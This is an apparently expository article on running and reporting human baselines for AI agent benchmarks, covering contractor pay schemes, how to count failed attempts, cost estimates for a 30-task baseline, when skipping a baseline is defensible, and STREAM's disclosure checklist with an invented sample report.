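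Work done without AI is becoming harder to get. In the trial METR described in February, one developer completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. METR also couldn't reliably measure the time developers spent on AI-assisted tasks when they ran several agents at once. Screen recordings would help separate work on the task from work on something else while an agent runs.

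### Pay, failures and repeat baselines

METR's contractors could sometimes earn more by dropping a hard task and starting an easier one. A new baseline can avoid this incentive by giving each person a fixed list of tasks and reserving two days for each task, so that stopping early doesn't make another task available.

The evaluator can then set pay to reward both persistence and speed. For a task with a 16-hour limit, the evaluator could pay people for the hours they work, but pay anyone who succeeds early for all 16. At $100 an hour, someone who gives up after six hours gets $600. Someone who succeeds after ten hours gets $1,600, as does someone who works for the full 16 and fails. But some people may sit at their desks with no hope of finishing. A bonus for partial progress would give them a reason to keep trying.

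The hourly rate affects who takes part. METR cut its rate from $150 to $50 between its two developer trials, and thinks this probably contributed to developers declining to take part or holding back tasks.

The evaluator should decide how to treat failures before the first attempt. An attempt that ends in a server crash can be repeated, because the crash is unrelated to the task's difficulty. Running out of time is evidence of difficulty, and so is giving up, unless the person plainly lacked the right expertise. Recording when and why each person stopped makes survival analysis possible later.

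*Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well models do tasks without writing out their reasoning, collected 733 human attempts, of which 495 (67.5%) succeeded. It estimates human times from only the correct attempts, but it also publishes the success rate, so readers can see what share of attempts it excluded.

How much the failures matter depends on the question. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* showed that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 relative to METR's baseliners collapses if well-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks. The same author's follow-up, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, estimates that under this assumption the date when models match people would only move from early to late 2026. Poor failure data was therefore a much bigger problem for claims about Claude Opus 4.5 than for the forecast.

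A baseline of unaided people should stay useful for years, but one that allows AI tools can be out of date within months. Evaluators can check a baseline with AI tools every six months or so by having new people do six of the 30 tasks, covering the full range of lengths, with current tools. This takes less work than repeating the full baseline for each new tool. The people must be new because the original baseliners will remember their solutions. If times fall by more than a third, the full baseline probably needs repeating.

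### What 30 long tasks would cost

With 30 tasks of 16 hours and three people per task, the paid time is

$$30 \times 16 \times 3 = 1{,}440 \text{ hours}$$

before any failed attempt. If the evaluator wants three successes per task, every failure requires another attempt. The table uses invented wages and assumes that every attempt costs 16 hours' pay.

| Hourly wage | Every attempt succeeds (1,440 hours) | 67.5% succeed (2,133 hours) | Half succeed (2,880 hours) |
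|---|---|---|---|
| $30, students | $43,200 | $64,000 | $86,400 |
| $100, contractors | $144,000 | about $213,000 | $288,000 |
| $300, laboratory researchers | $432,000 | $640,000 | $864,000 |

The middle success rate comes from *Think Fast*. Students would probably fail more often than researchers on specialist tasks, so the difference in cost between them would be smaller than the difference in wages.

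Recruiting people and checking their work also take time. If each person does three tasks, the basic design needs 30 people. Finding them might mean giving 60 applicants a two-hour test, which adds 120 hours. Reviewing each of the 90 attempts for two hours adds another 180. Together, these add about a fifth to the original 1,440 hours.

Stopping at three attempts per task, whether or not they succeed, keeps the cost down. But if half of all attempts fail, about one task in eight, or four of the 30, will have no successful attempt to time. The evaluator would have to estimate the missing times or use survival analysis.

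Another option is to test people on a random third of the tasks, which takes 480 hours, or $48,000 at the contractor wage. The evaluator can then use the results to correct the time estimates for the rest. In *APEX-Agents*, people took 81% of the estimated time, so a similar correction would turn a 16-hour estimate into about 13 hours. This works only if the estimates for the untested tasks are off by about the same proportion, so the random sample should include some of the longest tasks.

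### When a baseline isn't worth the money

Researchers may not run a human baseline even when it would be cheap. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark in which web agents gather information and produce documents, estimates that a baseline with one person per task would cost $4,950 before platform fees, based on 110 tasks at three hours each and $15 an hour. The paper reports no controlled baseline and instead uses editing logs to estimate how long annotators spent on the reference documents.

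A more principled reason to skip a baseline is that models already clearly beat people on the test, so the evaluator may learn very little by paying more people to take it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts this reason for not having human results, for example when weaker models have already scored far above human experts.

The note for METR calls making tasks and collecting baselines "super expensive" and says the team did the least work it could to get a sufficiently robust result. Costs also rise as models improve, because the tasks have to get longer. METR's February progress report says that even its expanded suite is nearly saturated. At 167 working hours a month, three attempts at one two-month task would take 1,002 hours and cost about $100,000 at $100 an hour, which is more than two-thirds of the basic cost of the whole 30-task baseline.

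This is a good reason not to repeat a baseline that models have far surpassed, but it doesn't justify never collecting one. Without human results, nobody can tell whether a model has surpassed people, or by how much. Comparing a model only with other models can also hide how capable they have all become, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes as a ratcheting effect.

Human attempts also reveal faulty tasks. The experts who redid tasks for *APEX-Agents* found a minor problem in 10% of them. Ying and colleagues paid 117 people $15 an hour to answer questions from nine benchmarks, mostly on subjective topics such as humour and morality. The participants' answers agreed with the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. A model that scored 100% on those benchmarks would match the benchmark authors' opinions rather than those of most people.

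So it makes sense to pay for one good baseline early on, then put the money into harder tasks once models are well ahead.

### What to disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has the most detailed checklist for reporting these choices. Its developers wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks, but say it would be relatively straightforward to extend it to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The items on human baselines carry over to agent benchmarks with a few additions:

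| STREAM item | Minimum | For full credit | What to add for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5(i-a) People | Number and qualifications, including field and education or experience | How the evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias | What people knew about the project beforehand |
| 5(i-b) Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing the statistics, and important differences from the AI test | How failures counted, and how many attempts are behind each score |
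| 5(i-c) Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluators motivated people, typical time spent, and any problems | Names and versions of AI tools, and whether unattended machine time counted |
| 5(ii-a) No baseline | A brief reason | Supporting details, such as a rough cost | Nothing, though legal limits on sharing weapons knowledge will rarely apply |
| 5(ii-b) Alternative comparison | Another way to interpret the score | Why the comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties | Who estimated any human times, and how |

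The first three items apply when there is a human baseline, and the last two when there isn't. The details about people, results and conditions have to be in the report itself, even if someone else collected the baseline or described it elsewhere. This matters for benchmarks such as RE-Bench and PaperBench, whose human results developers reuse for years.

A report on the 30-task baseline could meet the first three items in one paragraph. With invented results, it might read:

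> Thirty machine learning engineers, with a median of six years' experience, each attempted three tasks. We recruited them through two job boards and a university mailing list, and half of the applicants failed our two-hour coding test. The engineers had not seen the code before. They had 16 hours per task and typically worked for 12. They had web access but no AI tools, and earned $100 an hour, with full pay for finishing early. They succeeded in 54 of 90 attempts (60%, 95% confidence interval 50% to 70%), and we counted giving up as failure. Agents had the same instructions and time limit.

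Even careful studies can leave gaps in what they report. *Think Fast* gives full counts of attempts and successes but not of how many people took part, because its two data sources had no shared way to identify participants. Giving each person a single ID at the start would have solved this.

The best evidence on how often developers follow the checklist is from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). They scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the whole standard, which also covers matters such as grading. At least one of the three reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single evaluation met that many. The best Opus 4 evaluation met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best Gemini one met 5 of 19. For o3, one evaluation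 met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22.

All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, so developers wrote them without its guidance. Typical reports at the time were probably worse, because Reed and colleagues chose companies already among the most open. The researchers also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Nobody appears to have done the same count for 2026 reports, so current compliance is unknown.

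The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could not tell from it how the model performed against human experts, although the other two developers gave human scores for a version of the same virology test. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to find every correct answer instead of just one. A report that included the human scores would also have needed to disclose this difference.
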